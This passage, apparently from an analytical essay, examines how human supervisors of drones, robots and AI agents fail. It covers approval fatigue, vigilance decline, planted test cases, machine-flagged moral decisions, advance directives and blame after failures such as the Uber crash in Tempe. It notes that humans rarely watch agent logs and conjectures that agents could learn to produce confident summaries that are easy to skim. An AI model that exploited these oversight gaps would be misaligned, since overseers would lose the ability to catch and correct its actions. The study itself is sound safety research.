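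Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits for the agents, planned the work with them and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched an agent at work, and when they did, they only skimmed its log. Human takeover depends on this kind of watching. The developers' choice was often reasonable, because they gave agents small tasks and could correct the code afterwards. A drone supervisor can't fully correct a mistake afterwards, because deleting the footage doesn't undo a man's experience of a drone descending to film his face.

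The developers also assumed that an agent had done what its plan described. A drone supervisor makes a similar assumption when relying on a display of the drone's next planned action. The developers found code they had not written hard to understand, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size.

People who keep receiving an agent's requests for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* discusses as "approval fatigue". The arithmetic is the same as for the drone. If an agent asks 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 should be refused, a user who approves everything will typically go days without a mistake and save a lot of time.

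The same paper argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It extends Bainbridge's point that unused skills decay to people who delegate their work to agents, and adds that these people may also lose the scepticism they need to check the agents' work. If developers then train new agents on what users approved, careless approvals could teach the agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. This feedback loop is a conjecture, and much of the evidence for the other claims comes from self-reports or from studies of people who use AI rather than oversee it.

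One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. That makes the job harder, but it doesn't prove people can't learn it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their earlier results. They made extra checks equally often in both rounds but understood the evidence better in the second.

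All these studies concern software defects, not moral decisions. A programmer can run a test to confirm a suspected defect, but no test can settle whether filming a man is justified. Moral supervision is probably harder than reviewing code for this reason, though these studies can't show how much harder.

### Moral deskilling

People may also lose moral skills. In "Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age" (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that people acquire moral skill much as Aristotle thought, by repeatedly making moral choices in real situations. When machines make those choices instead, people lose that practice. Vallor calls the loss of skill moral deskilling, by analogy with the many craft skills that factory machines made redundant.

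Supervisors still lose practice at moral decisions under human takeover, because they no longer make most of the small ones. A police officer on foot decides many times a day whom to approach, how closely to look at them and when to leave them alone. A drone supervisor who takes over twice a month gets far less practice, and makes those decisions from a distance, without seeing how the person reacts.

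It is hard to say how much skill supervisors would lose. They still make moral choices at home and among friends, which may maintain their general judgement but would do less for specialised skills, such as judging from above how intrusive a drone is. The nursing students in Zia and colleagues' trial lost some of their gain in moral sensitivity within three months, but a habit built over a career may last much longer. Vallor treats deskilling as a risk rather than a certainty, and thinks technology could also help people develop moral skills.

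### Rotation

Employers can replace supervisors before their attention fades. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that rest breaks at least partly restore vigilance, and Mackworth's results suggest keeping watches to half an hour or less. But each replacement first has to learn what the drones have been doing, as the plant operators Bainbridge described had to before each shift. If this takes 15 minutes, each supervisor works 45 minutes for every half-hour watch, and the employer needs 50% more staff. The supervisor also spends those 15 minutes watching, so their attention may already be declining when the watch begins.

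Rotation therefore suits watching a gate camera, where a newcomer can understand the situation at a glance, better than it suits a long search. It suits surgery least, because a surgeon who arrived halfway through would not know the patient.

### Planted cases

If people miss sensitive decisions because they are rare, an employer can make them seem more common by planting artificial ones. Airports in many countries already do this. Their X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a gun or a bomb to the scan of a traveller's bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test.

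In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested planted targets on students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The planted targets raised the share of real ones that the students found, with hardly any false alarms. In another experiment, the students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because planted targets led people to look first at shapes that resembled them.

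This is a serious limitation for moral supervision, because planted cases, like a list of triggers, can cover only what somebody has thought of.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven measures, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets. The bursts also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues list other measures that failed to remove the effect, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

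Experimenters have also reduced misses by giving people false feedback that exaggerates how many targets they have missed. An employer who tried this would lose the supervisors' trust once they found out.

Planted cases would let an employer measure supervisors' attention, even if they did not improve it. An employer can't count the real decisions that a supervisor missed, but it knows how many cases it planted. To raise the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100, it would have to plant about nine cases per 1,000 decisions, or roughly two per shift. After 20 shifts, a supervisor who had caught 36 of 40 would have a measured hit rate of 90 per cent, with a margin of error of about nine points. The tests would have to look exactly like real video, and supervisors would have to treat every case as real, because a supervisor who thinks a case is probably a test may hesitate when the person is real.

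### Active tasks

Supervisors can also do some of the work themselves. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, it is well established that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. A drone supervisor might fly one drone by hand for ten minutes every hour, which would also preserve some of the skill needed for a takeover. But complacency arises when manual tasks compete with monitoring, so somebody else should watch the other drones during those ten minutes.

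A better task would direct attention to the people on the screen. Before seeing a match score, the supervisor could state who the planned action would affect and whether they would object. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends similar measures, such as having users record their own view before they see the agent's. Doing this ten times per shift, at ten seconds each, would take less than two minutes. If supervisors had to do it for all 200 actions, they would probably start answering without looking, as people do with an agent's requests for permission.

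## Sharing the moral supervision with the machine

Rotation, planted cases and active tasks all leave the monitoring to the supervisor, but designers can also give part of it to the machine. Van der Waa and colleagues, who described the "human moral decision maker" pattern, proposed three alternatives in which the machine explains the situation, watches for moral decisions, or makes them. A year later, van der Waa and colleagues tried a fourth, in which the supervisor and the machine divide the cases between them.

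| Arrangement | What the machine does | What the supervisor does | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Explains the moral context once the supervisor steps in | Watches for moral decisions and makes them | The explanation may sway the decision |
| Coactive | Watches for moral decisions, calls the supervisor and helps to decide | Waits on standby, then decides | Nobody sees the decisions that the machine fails to flag |
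| Divided cases | Keeps the less sensitive decisions and passes on the rest | Makes the sensitive decisions and may overrule the division | It is hard to keep track of both sets of cases |
| Autonomous | Makes every decision from values or instructions it received earlier | Gives the instructions | The instructions may not fit the case |

One of the main advantages of the basic pattern was that it needed no moral competence from the machine. The supported and coactive patterns require some. A machine that explains the moral context has to pick out the facts that matter, and one that flags a moral decision has to detect that it is coming. Van der Waa and colleagues call a machine that can do part of this work a partial artificial moral agent, and it doesn't have to be able to determine the right decision.

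In 2020, this was a lot to expect of a machine. Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that language models could now explain a moral context, but are weaker evidence that a model could raise a flag.

### A machine that explains

In the supported pattern, the supervisor watches only for moral decisions and no longer follows the search. When they stop the drone outside the clinic, it reports what they missed. This might include that the man matches the thief only in his jacket and height, that the clinic behind him treats addiction, and that the thief has robbed two people this week. In van der Waa and colleagues' example of the surgeon and the complication, the robot would repeat what the patient had decided about quality of life.

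The pattern may save less work than it seems to. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that watching for moral decisions could be as tiring as doing both jobs, and a supervisor with less to follow is more prone to underload. The explanation also comes only after the supervisor has stepped in, so it can't help with a decision that nobody notices.

Explanations also take time to read. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds. In the earlier example with a 30-second time budget, the supervisor who was following the drone had 5 seconds to spare. Even if reading the explanation replaced the 10 seconds they took to work things out, the extra 5 seconds would use up that margin.

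People in a hurry may not read a machine's explanations. In a 2021 study, van der Waa and colleagues had seven health professionals play the doctor in a simulated emergency unit during a pandemic, sending each of 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients grew worse while they waited. The professionals did this alone, then with a machine that advised them, then with one that handled some of the patients, and finally with one that made all the decisions. The machine offered explanations in all three roles, but the professionals seldom used them. One said that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. Afterwards, all seven called the explanations useful, so whether supervisors say they like a display is a poor guide to whether they use it.

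An explanation can also bias the person who does read it. If the drone mentions the two robberies first, the supervisor will probably be more willing to film the man than if it starts with the clinic, even though both statements are true. In the basic pattern, the supervisor could compare the explanation with what they had seen of the search, but a supervisor who has stopped following the search has much less to compare it with.

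### A machine that raises the flag

In the coactive pattern, the supervisor is on standby and may be doing unrelated work. The machine calls the supervisor when it detects a moral decision. It then explains the situation and helps with the decision, for instance by ruling out some options or suggesting ones that turned out well in the past.

Having the machine flag morally sensitive decisions makes these rare cases much easier for the supervisor to catch. Suppose that one decision in 1,000 is sensitive, and that the machine flags 80 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 decisions, 100 are sensitive. The machine flags 80 of them and 999 others, a total of 1,079, or about two in a shift of 200 decisions. More than 7 per cent of the flagged decisions are sensitive, compared with 0.1 per cent of all decisions, so the supervisor has a much better reason to look closely.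 If they recognise nine in ten of the sensitive decisions flagged, they catch 72 of the 100.

The supervisor is busy with something else and never sees the 20 decisions that the machine failed to flag. A designer could also ask the supervisor to keep watching, but automation bias makes people slow to look for what a system has not pointed out.

A supervisor who comes from unrelated work also starts with no situation awareness, so they need a longer handover. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same problem for AI agents, where passing a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. Approval fatigue is also a risk, because people develop what *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls a "zone of indifference", a range of decisions that they accept without scrutiny. A flag is therefore useful only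 if people still scrutinize the decisions it marks.

The designer of the flag decides in advance what counts as a moral decision. In the 2021 triage simulation, the machine scored each patient. When it shared the patients with a professional, it handed two patients over to the professional if they had the same score and only one bed was free. It would not have flagged two patients who scored 2.50 and 2.75, although such a small difference hardly settles who should get the bed.

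### Predicting what people find sensitive

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, based the flag on a prediction of how morally sensitive people would find a decision. They worked with the Rotterdam Fire Brigade, which has a firefighting robot, on four decisions that come up in a burning building:

- whether to search for victims or fight the fire
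- whether to put out a fire or evacuate a mildly injured victim first
- whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire
- whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim

Expert firefighters chose the features that mattered most for each decision. Then 54 people rated how sensitive the decisions were in different circumstances, which produced 1,153 data points. Verhagen and colleagues used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted the ratings. For a rescue, the formula is

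*M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D*

*M* is the predicted moral sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to 6. *R* is the number of minutes the building can burn before it collapses. *T* is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above. *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if the victim is far from it.

If the building is hot and the victim is far from the source, *T* and *D* are both 0. *M* is then 6.47 − 3.00 = 3.47 with 60 minutes left and 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47 with 40 minutes left.

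To determine which decisions a robot should hand over to a human, Verhagen and colleagues also asked people how comfortable they would be if a machine made them. On average, people became uncomfortable at a sensitivity of 4.2. The researchers then programmed two simulated robots with thresholds on either side of that point. The less autonomous robot hands over decisions that score above 3.5, and the more autonomous one hands over only those above 5.0.

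| Minutes left | Temperature | Victim | *M* | Who decides, threshold 3.5 | Who decides, threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Above the limit | Far from the source | 3.47 | Robot | Robot |
| 40 | Above the limit | Far from the source | 4.47 | Human | Robot |
| 20 | Above the limit | Far from the source | 5.47 | Human | Human |
| 20 | Above the limit | Close to the source | 4.99 | Human | Robot |
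| 20 | Below the limit | Far from the source | 3.56 | Human | Robot |

With 20 minutes left in a hot building, the more autonomous robot calls the supervisor about a victim far from the fire's source but decides by itself about a victim near the source. When the temperature is below the limit, *M* can't exceed 4.56, so this robot never hands a rescue decision to the supervisor.

These oddities arise because the formula predicts how people reacted to a decision, which may differ from how much is at stake. In the formula for finding the source of the fire, one known victim adds 3.76 to the score, while several victims add 3.26. In the formula for choosing between searching and firefighting, they add 4.63 and 4.65. Perhaps people thought that the right choice becomes clearer when more lives are at risk. But for these two decisions, a robot would be no more likely to call its supervisor when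 there are ten victims than when there is one.

Such a formula is a list of weighted triggers, and like any other list, it misses whatever its designers left out. None of the four formulas includes whether a victim is a child, so the robot would treat a child's rescue like anybody else's. Verhagen and colleagues think their method would work in other fields. To use it for a drone, designers would have to choose new features and collect new ratings, and they would probably not think to include grey jackets at a demonstration.

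### Two robots and 72 supervisors

Verhagen and colleagues then tested the robots on 72 people, recruited from their university and personal contacts. Each person spent up to 15 minutes supervising each robot in turn, in simulated buildings with 14 offices. Whenever one of the four decisions came up, the robot announced the predicted sensitivity and who would decide. The supervisor could always overrule that assignment by taking over the decision or giving it to the robot.

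One group of participants received only this basic information. A second group also saw how much each feature added to the predicted sensitivity. A third group saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options.

The less autonomous robot handed 71 per cent of decisions to people, and the more autonomous one 19 per cent. People had more moral trust in the less autonomous robot, meaning they found it more ethical and sincere, and they overruled it less. Neither their trust in the robots' competence nor the share of victims rescued differed significantly between the two.

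Only 53 per cent of participants noticed a difference between the robots. If supervisors can't tell a robot that keeps 29 per cent of moral decisions from one that keeps 81 per cent, they are unlikely to notice when a software update moves the threshold. In some tasks this would not matter. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes a study by Hemmer and colleagues in which performance and satisfaction rose when a machine delegated work to people, whether or not they knew about the delegation. But a moral supervisor has to know which decisions the machine keeps in order to judge whether it should keep them.

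Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement. Only the 38 people who noticed the difference between the robots could compare them on this point, and 22 of them preferred the less autonomous robot, while 11 preferred the more autonomous one. People also overruled the more autonomous robot more often, which is stronger evidence for the conclusion.

People who saw the possible consequences took over more decisions than those in the other two groups. With the more autonomous robot, they also took over more often as sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the other groups took over about equally often at every level. This suggests that showing consequences helped people choose the right decisions to take over. But across all three groups, people took over only 27 per cent of the decisions that the more autonomous robot kept at a sensitivity of 4.2 or more, which were the ones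 most people had said they would not want a machine to make.

Seeing consequences did not significantly raise measured human control. Verhagen and colleagues scored control on five components:

- how far the supervisor felt in control
- how well they knew the situation, measured with SAGAT questions
- how well they understood the robot
- how often they stepped in when they should and held back when they should
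- how morally responsible they felt

The overall score is the lowest of the five, on the principle that supervision is only as good as its weakest part. A supervisor who scores 0.45 for understanding the robot, 0.60 for stepping in at the right times, and at least 0.70 for the other three has an overall score of 0.45. If seeing the consequences raised the score for stepping in to 0.90, the overall score would still be 0.45.

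Poor understanding of the robot was the most common main weakness, in 39 per cent of the scores. Among people who were shown consequences, stepping in at the wrong times was the main weakness in only 4 per cent of cases, compared with 10 and 16 per cent in the other groups. But a weak sense of control was the main weakness in 24 per cent, compared with 17 and 16. Verhagen and colleagues think that taking over more decisions demanded more of people. Showing consequences may therefore help people choose better which decisions to take over, but add to the workload that sharing was meant to reduce.

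Average control was higher with the less autonomous robot, but only slightly, at 51 per cent against 47.

The researchers wrote the lists of consequences by hand before the experiment, since they knew what could happen in the simulation. A robot in a real fire would have to work out the consequences itself, which takes much more moral competence than adding up four numbers. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes a system for real firefighting robots with a simpler kind of explanation, in which the robot proposes where to go next and gives its reasons while driving there by itself. The dissertation also reports early evidence that people judge more accurately how far to trust a machine when they act jointly with it, which is a point in favour of sharing the work rather than only watching.

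### Triage with a machine

When a person and a machine draw on the same scarce resources, each one's decisions limit what the other can do. In van der Waa and colleagues' study, health professionals shared patients with a machine, and every intensive care bed the machine filled was one they could no longer use. Five of them therefore tried to follow the machine's patients as well as their own and struggled to keep an overview. Two others trusted the machine with its share and had more time for their own patients, so dividing the cases reduced the work only for those who did not keep checking the machine's.

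The division was also faster, and one professional left patients with the machine so that they would get care sooner. This could well be the right choice when delay is harmful, but it means that time pressure, as well as moral sensitivity, determined which patients got a human decision.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, ran a similar simulation with 21 people from outside medicine. Participants had three intensive care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients. Each participant did the task four times, with new patients each time: alone, with advice from a machine, dividing the patients with a machine, and with a machine that made all the decisions. An expert in medical triage judged which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines.

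Compliance was highest when people divided the patients with the machine, and next highest when it advised them. When the machine decided everything, compliance was not significantly better than when people worked alone. The amount of control people reported feeling did not differ significantly between the four conditions, even between those who made every decision themselves and those who left every decision to the machine.

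An employer therefore can't find out whether supervisors are in control just by asking them. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that drivers were poor judges of how well they understood the traffic. However, the comparison used only 19 people's answers, so it could have missed a real difference. The professionals in the earlier study said in interviews that they felt no control when they could not overrule the machine. Van den Bosch and colleagues also admit that somebody who had controlled nothing could give a high rating on one of their questions, which asked whether care had been well distributed.

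Another weakness of the comparison with working alone is that everybody worked alone first, so some of the later improvement may have come from practice. The researchers varied the order of the other three conditions, which makes the differences between them more reliable.

Only 54 per cent of decisions complied with the guidelines, mostly because there were too few beds. Some participants also broke a guideline on purpose. If a severely ill patient was fit enough to survive on the ward, they kept an intensive care bed free for a sicker patient who might arrive later. This followed the guidelines better for the patients as a group, but a supervisor who checked the machine's decisions one patient at a time would count such a choice as a mistake.

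People found the work morally less burdensome when the machine made all the decisions. That could help hospital staff in a crisis, who may otherwise be distressed by the choices they had to make. But several participants said they felt less involved, and the professionals in the 2021 study felt less responsible for the patients. A supervisor who feels this way has less reason to check the machine.

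### Advice that people follow too readily

Advice can influence people's decisions, even though it looks like the safest way to share the work because it leaves every decision with them. Three of the seven professionals in van der Waa and colleagues' study preferred it to the other arrangements. When the advice matched their own decision, they took this as confirmation, and when it differed, many changed their decision. They assumed the advice reflected what doctors in general would do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best".

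The researchers had based the machine's advice on the choices of ten people without medical expertise, who had assigned care to each patient as if beds were unlimited. The professionals were therefore following laypeople who had never faced the shortage that made the decisions difficult. Although the professionals had been told to stay critical, they felt too rushed to read the machine's explanations.

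People also follow biased advice. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021) reports an experiment in which participants did triage with either a biased or an unbiased adviser that gave no explanations. They failed to resist the bias or to correct for it in the results. Explanations might have exposed the bias, but only to people who had time to read them.

Bias in advice is harder to notice than a mistake, because each piece of advice may be defensible. Suppose a system recommends intensive care for 60 per cent of borderline male patients and 40 per cent of borderline female patients. A doctor who sees four of each would typically see it recommended for two or three of the men and one or two of the women, a difference that could easily be chance. The pattern becomes clear over hundreds of patients, so somebody should look for it in the records, since the doctor on duty can't be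 expected to find it.

### Instructions given in advance

Some decisions leave no time for the machine to flag them, explain them or give advice. In the autonomous pattern, people state their values beforehand, designers build those values into the machine, and the machine makes the moral decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues considered this impossible with the technology of 2020. They expected it to be hard to find out what people's values are and, because values change, to know when to ask again.

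The triage simulations show how much can go wrong between stating a value and applying it. In the 2021 version, a patient started with 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average or 1 for mild. Before the task, each professional answered questions about whether age, profession, gender and family should affect priority. Each factor they chose added or subtracted 0.25 points. A patient with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, and one with at least 1.5 to the ward.

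Suppose a professional gives priority to people under 60, medical workers and parents.

| Patient | Symptoms | Adjustments | Total | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired teacher of 70, no children | Severe: 3 | −0.75 | 2.25 | Ward |
| Nurse of 40, two children | Average: 2 | +0.75 | 2.75 | Intensive care |

The less ill patient gets the intensive care bed. The professional may have meant these factors to decide only between two equally ill patients, but was not asked how much each factor should count.

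People may also not act on the values they state. In an experiment by Van den Bosch and colleagues, participants' triage decisions were unrelated to what they had said about age, gender, marital status and profession. The researchers suggest that participants may have had no real convictions about these factors, and that abstract questions don't arouse the emotions that an actual choice does. If so, a machine that applied the stated values would be following answers that its supervisor did not much care about.

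*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a more thorough way of giving instructions, the advance control directive. It is for military systems that act too fast for a person to step in, as in cyber defence, or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive, as in long undersea surveillance voyages. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they become unable to decide.

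A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts, and rehearse the system's decisions in simulation. They would slow down a cyberattack so that they could consider each step, and speed up a voyage so that its few important moments came close together. The directive would describe the system, the conditions and missions it is intended for, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also have to cover inaction, such as whether an unmanned vessel on a secret mission should reveal itself to help people on a stranded boat.

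Before an operation, a surgeon and a patient could similarly agree that the robot may close a bleeding vessel at once, unless doing so would put the patient's speech at risk. The robot could then act within a second on a decision they had taken the time to consider.

The main objection is that nobody can foresee every case. A directive that took account of ten yes-or-no facts would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a commander who spent a minute on each would need about 17 hours. Twenty facts would produce more than a million combinations, which would take about two years of nonstop work. The commander therefore has to write general rules, which will cover some combinations that nobody considered.

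Medicine's experience with advance care directives supports the objection. Devitt cites a review which found that these directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life are complicated and a patient's condition changes quickly. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions that people can plan for, and that the machine will keep to what was agreed. But a doctor can see that a directive was written for a different situation, while a machine that never departs from its instructions will follow them even when they no longer make sense.

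In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) argue that people can keep meaningful control through advance instructions if they correctly anticipate the situations that will arise. In their example, someone plans a drone's route over a village to avoid sacred buildings. If the drone then meets a funeral procession, the planner may have lost control, because nobody gave instructions for that situation.

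One way to reduce this risk is to limit how far ahead people have to look. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe the Harpy, a weapon that circles for up to two hours searching for a particular kind of radar and attacks it without further orders. Its operator has to foresee only the next two hours, and its designers did not intend it for unpredictable places such as cities.

In unpredictable places, people can give the machine a goal and let it choose the actions, as drivers do when they enter a destination into a navigation system. The operator then has to understand how the machine turns goals into actions. A drone told to "search the village respectfully" might well stay away from a funeral there, but the machine would be deciding what respect requires, which is the kind of judgement that human takeover was meant to leave to people.

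A directive could also require the drone to halt and call its supervisor whenever it meets something the planner did not foresee. This would suit a drone that can circle while it waits, but not a robot dealing with a bleed. However, a drone with no concept of a funeral would classify the procession as a group of people walking slowly along a road, which the planner did foresee, so it would not call. To call when it should, the drone would need the same ability to recognise a moral decision that the coactive pattern requires.

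## Who is responsible for a missed decision

Van der Waa and colleagues say that one advantage of the "human moral decision maker" pattern is that the supervisor is responsible for every moral decision, whether made or missed. They add that team design patterns assign responsibility but do not define it in law. Whether the supervisor is responsible for all of these decisions depends on what "responsible" means.

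In a chapter on civilian deaths in war, Devitt (2023) borrows a list of meanings of "responsible" from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI. People are causally responsible for an event if they brought it about, legally responsible if they are liable for it, and morally responsible if they must answer for it. They have role responsibility if it was their duty to do something about it. "Responsible" can also mean trustworthy.

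An employer can assign role responsibility in a job description, but not moral responsibility. If a drone films a man outside a clinic, it was the supervisor's job to watch for that, but whether they deserve blame depends on what they could have known and done.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held that a person is morally responsible for what happened only if they had some control over it and knew enough about what they were doing.

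*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) divides control into two parts. A supervisor has causal power if they can make a real difference, for example with a working stop button. They have self-control if they can choose and carry out any of the available actions. A person who is having a seizure or has not slept for two days lacks self-control in this sense. Sterz and colleagues call the knowledge condition epistemic access. The supervisor only needs to know enough about the drone, the man and the effect of the stop button to do the job.

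The control condition is closely related to the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers associate with Kant. Under this principle, a person has a duty to do something only if they can do it. If nobody could have stopped the drone in time, the supervisor had no duty to stop it, and it would be unfair to blame them for failing. One objection is that somebody who promises to be in two places at noon seems to have a duty to be in both. But a defender of the principle can reply that the person's fault was making the second promise.

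The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a man who sees a child drowning and is too lazy to help. He doesn't know that sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. Fischer and Ravizza think he is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he is to blame for not trying. A supervisor who ignores a drone, not knowing that its stop button is broken, is in the same position. An inquiry should therefore find out both whether the supervisor tried to stop the drone and whether trying would have worked.

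### Three supervisors

Suppose three supervisors each miss a drone that films the man outside the clinic.

The first operator is supervising four drones and has 30 seconds to do what would take an attentive person 25, but is watching football on a phone. The second is attentive, but the employer has assigned them twelve drones. Checking each one takes three seconds, so checking them all takes 36, and a drone can pick somebody out and start filming between checks. The third notices the drone at once, but it is flying so fast that the operator has only 20 of the 25 seconds needed.

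| Supervisor | Knowledge | Control | To blame for the missed decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked away | Had none, but could easily have had it | Could have stopped the drone | Yes |
| Overloaded by design | Had none, and could not reliably have had it | Had a working button, but did not know when to press it | Not unless there was an earlier fault |
| Had no time | Had it | Could not act soon enough | No |

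Only the supervisor who looked away is responsible for the missed decision, though the drone's log might look the same in all three cases. That supervisor was reckless if they knew the drone might profile somebody during the match and watched the match anyway, and negligent if the possibility never occurred to them. Devitt counts both as faults.

Overload is a matter of degree, so it doesn't automatically excuse the second supervisor for everything. They still chose where to look. If they spent a minute watching one drone's view of the harbour for pleasure, they are partly to blame for what the other eleven drones did in that minute.

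### Faults that come earlier

The supervisor who was watching football didn't know that the drone had begun to film. That ignorance would excuse them if only that moment counted, but most people would trace the blame back to an earlier choice, as they do with a drunk driver. The supervisor had both control and knowledge when they picked up the phone. Devitt also argues that ignorance excuses people unless their own actions kept them from being informed.

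Tracing works only if the earlier choice was a fault and the person could have foreseen roughly what it might lead to. The philosopher Manuel Vargas objects that people often could not have foreseen the outcome, because the choices that shaped them lie far in the past. In other cases, the earlier choice was not a fault. A supervisor does nothing wrong by sitting up all night with a sick child, but may be wrong to start a shift without telling anybody how tired they are.

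It is harder to say whether the overloaded supervisor was at fault for accepting the job. They freely agreed to watch twelve drones, but they would be at fault only if they knew, or had good reason to suspect, that the job was impossible. New supervisors seldom know this. The employer told them that other people manage, and people are poor judges of their own awareness, as Lu and colleagues found with drivers. An experienced surgeon who agrees to watch three surgical robots at once has much less of an excuse, because they know how quickly a patient can bleed.

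The supervisor may also have had no reasonable alternative. If refusing the job meant losing their income, and somebody else would have taken it, accepting it was at most a small fault. The fault grows as they learn more. After a month of missed decisions, they should tell their manager that they can't keep up. If they do and the manager changes nothing, most of the blame passes to the manager.

Even if the supervisor was at fault for accepting the job, tracing responsibility back to earlier choices also leads to the employer, who usually had more information and more freedom. The employer could have counted the drones, timed the takeovers and hired a second person.

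### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was traveling at 45 miles an hour.

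| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looked up at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | She began to steer left |
| 0 seconds | The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |

By the time the system detected that a crash was imminent, it was too late for the braking its designers allowed. They had ruled out emergency braking that could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to act instead. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

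The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. A rough calculation supports this. At 45 miles an hour, the car covered about 20 metres a second, so it was about 113 metres away when the system detected Herzberg. A driver who took 2.25 seconds to react, the average for urgent takeovers in Zhang and colleagues' review, and then braked hard at 7 m/s² would have stopped in about 74 metres. To stop in time, Vasquez would have had to see Herzberg about 3.7 seconds before the impact. A person may see less at night than a car's sensors do, but the road had street lighting, and even a late reaction would have slowed the car.

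The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and found that Uber had done too little to guard against it. Uber's risk assessment procedures were inadequate and its oversight of operators was ineffective, which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. It also found that Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs contributed to the crash, as did Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

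Fortune (2019) adds that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut safety drivers from two per car to one, while its competitor Cruise used two. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have begun braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reports. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone. One of them argued that with a single employee in the car, a crash was only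 a matter of time, and the prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

On the evidence, Vasquez meets the conditions of responsibility. She could have stopped the car, and she didn't know she needed to because she was looking at a phone. Her best defence is that she couldn't control her attention. Sterz and colleagues write that oversight fails if the work is so dull that a normal person can't help letting their mind wander. But repeatedly looking at a screen is different from letting one's mind wander. If she was reading work messages on a work phone, Uber deserves more of the blame, because it should have made sure that nobody read them while supervising a car.

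Uber also meets the conditions, if companies can be morally responsible at all. It decided how many people sat in the car and whether the Volvo's automatic emergency braking would work, and it had months to think about both. The prosecutors' decision not to charge Uber doesn't show that it wasn't morally responsible, because a criminal case needs an offence and enough proof. The order in which the NTSB listed the causes isn't a ranking of blame either. The agency doesn't assign fault, and American law bars people from using its reports as evidence in claims for damages.

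### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators can protect a technology's reputation much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When a complex system fails, the nearest person takes the blame for something they had only limited control over.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought there was too much water in the system, and part of the core melted. No instrument showed the water level directly, and the one they relied on misled them. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers blamed human error, meaning errors by the operators rather than by the people who had designed the control room.

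Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Under American certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the takeover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault under those rules. Rules for drones could easily have the same effect. If a regulator certified a drone because it gave 30 seconds' notice, any supervisor who needed longer would automatically be at fault.

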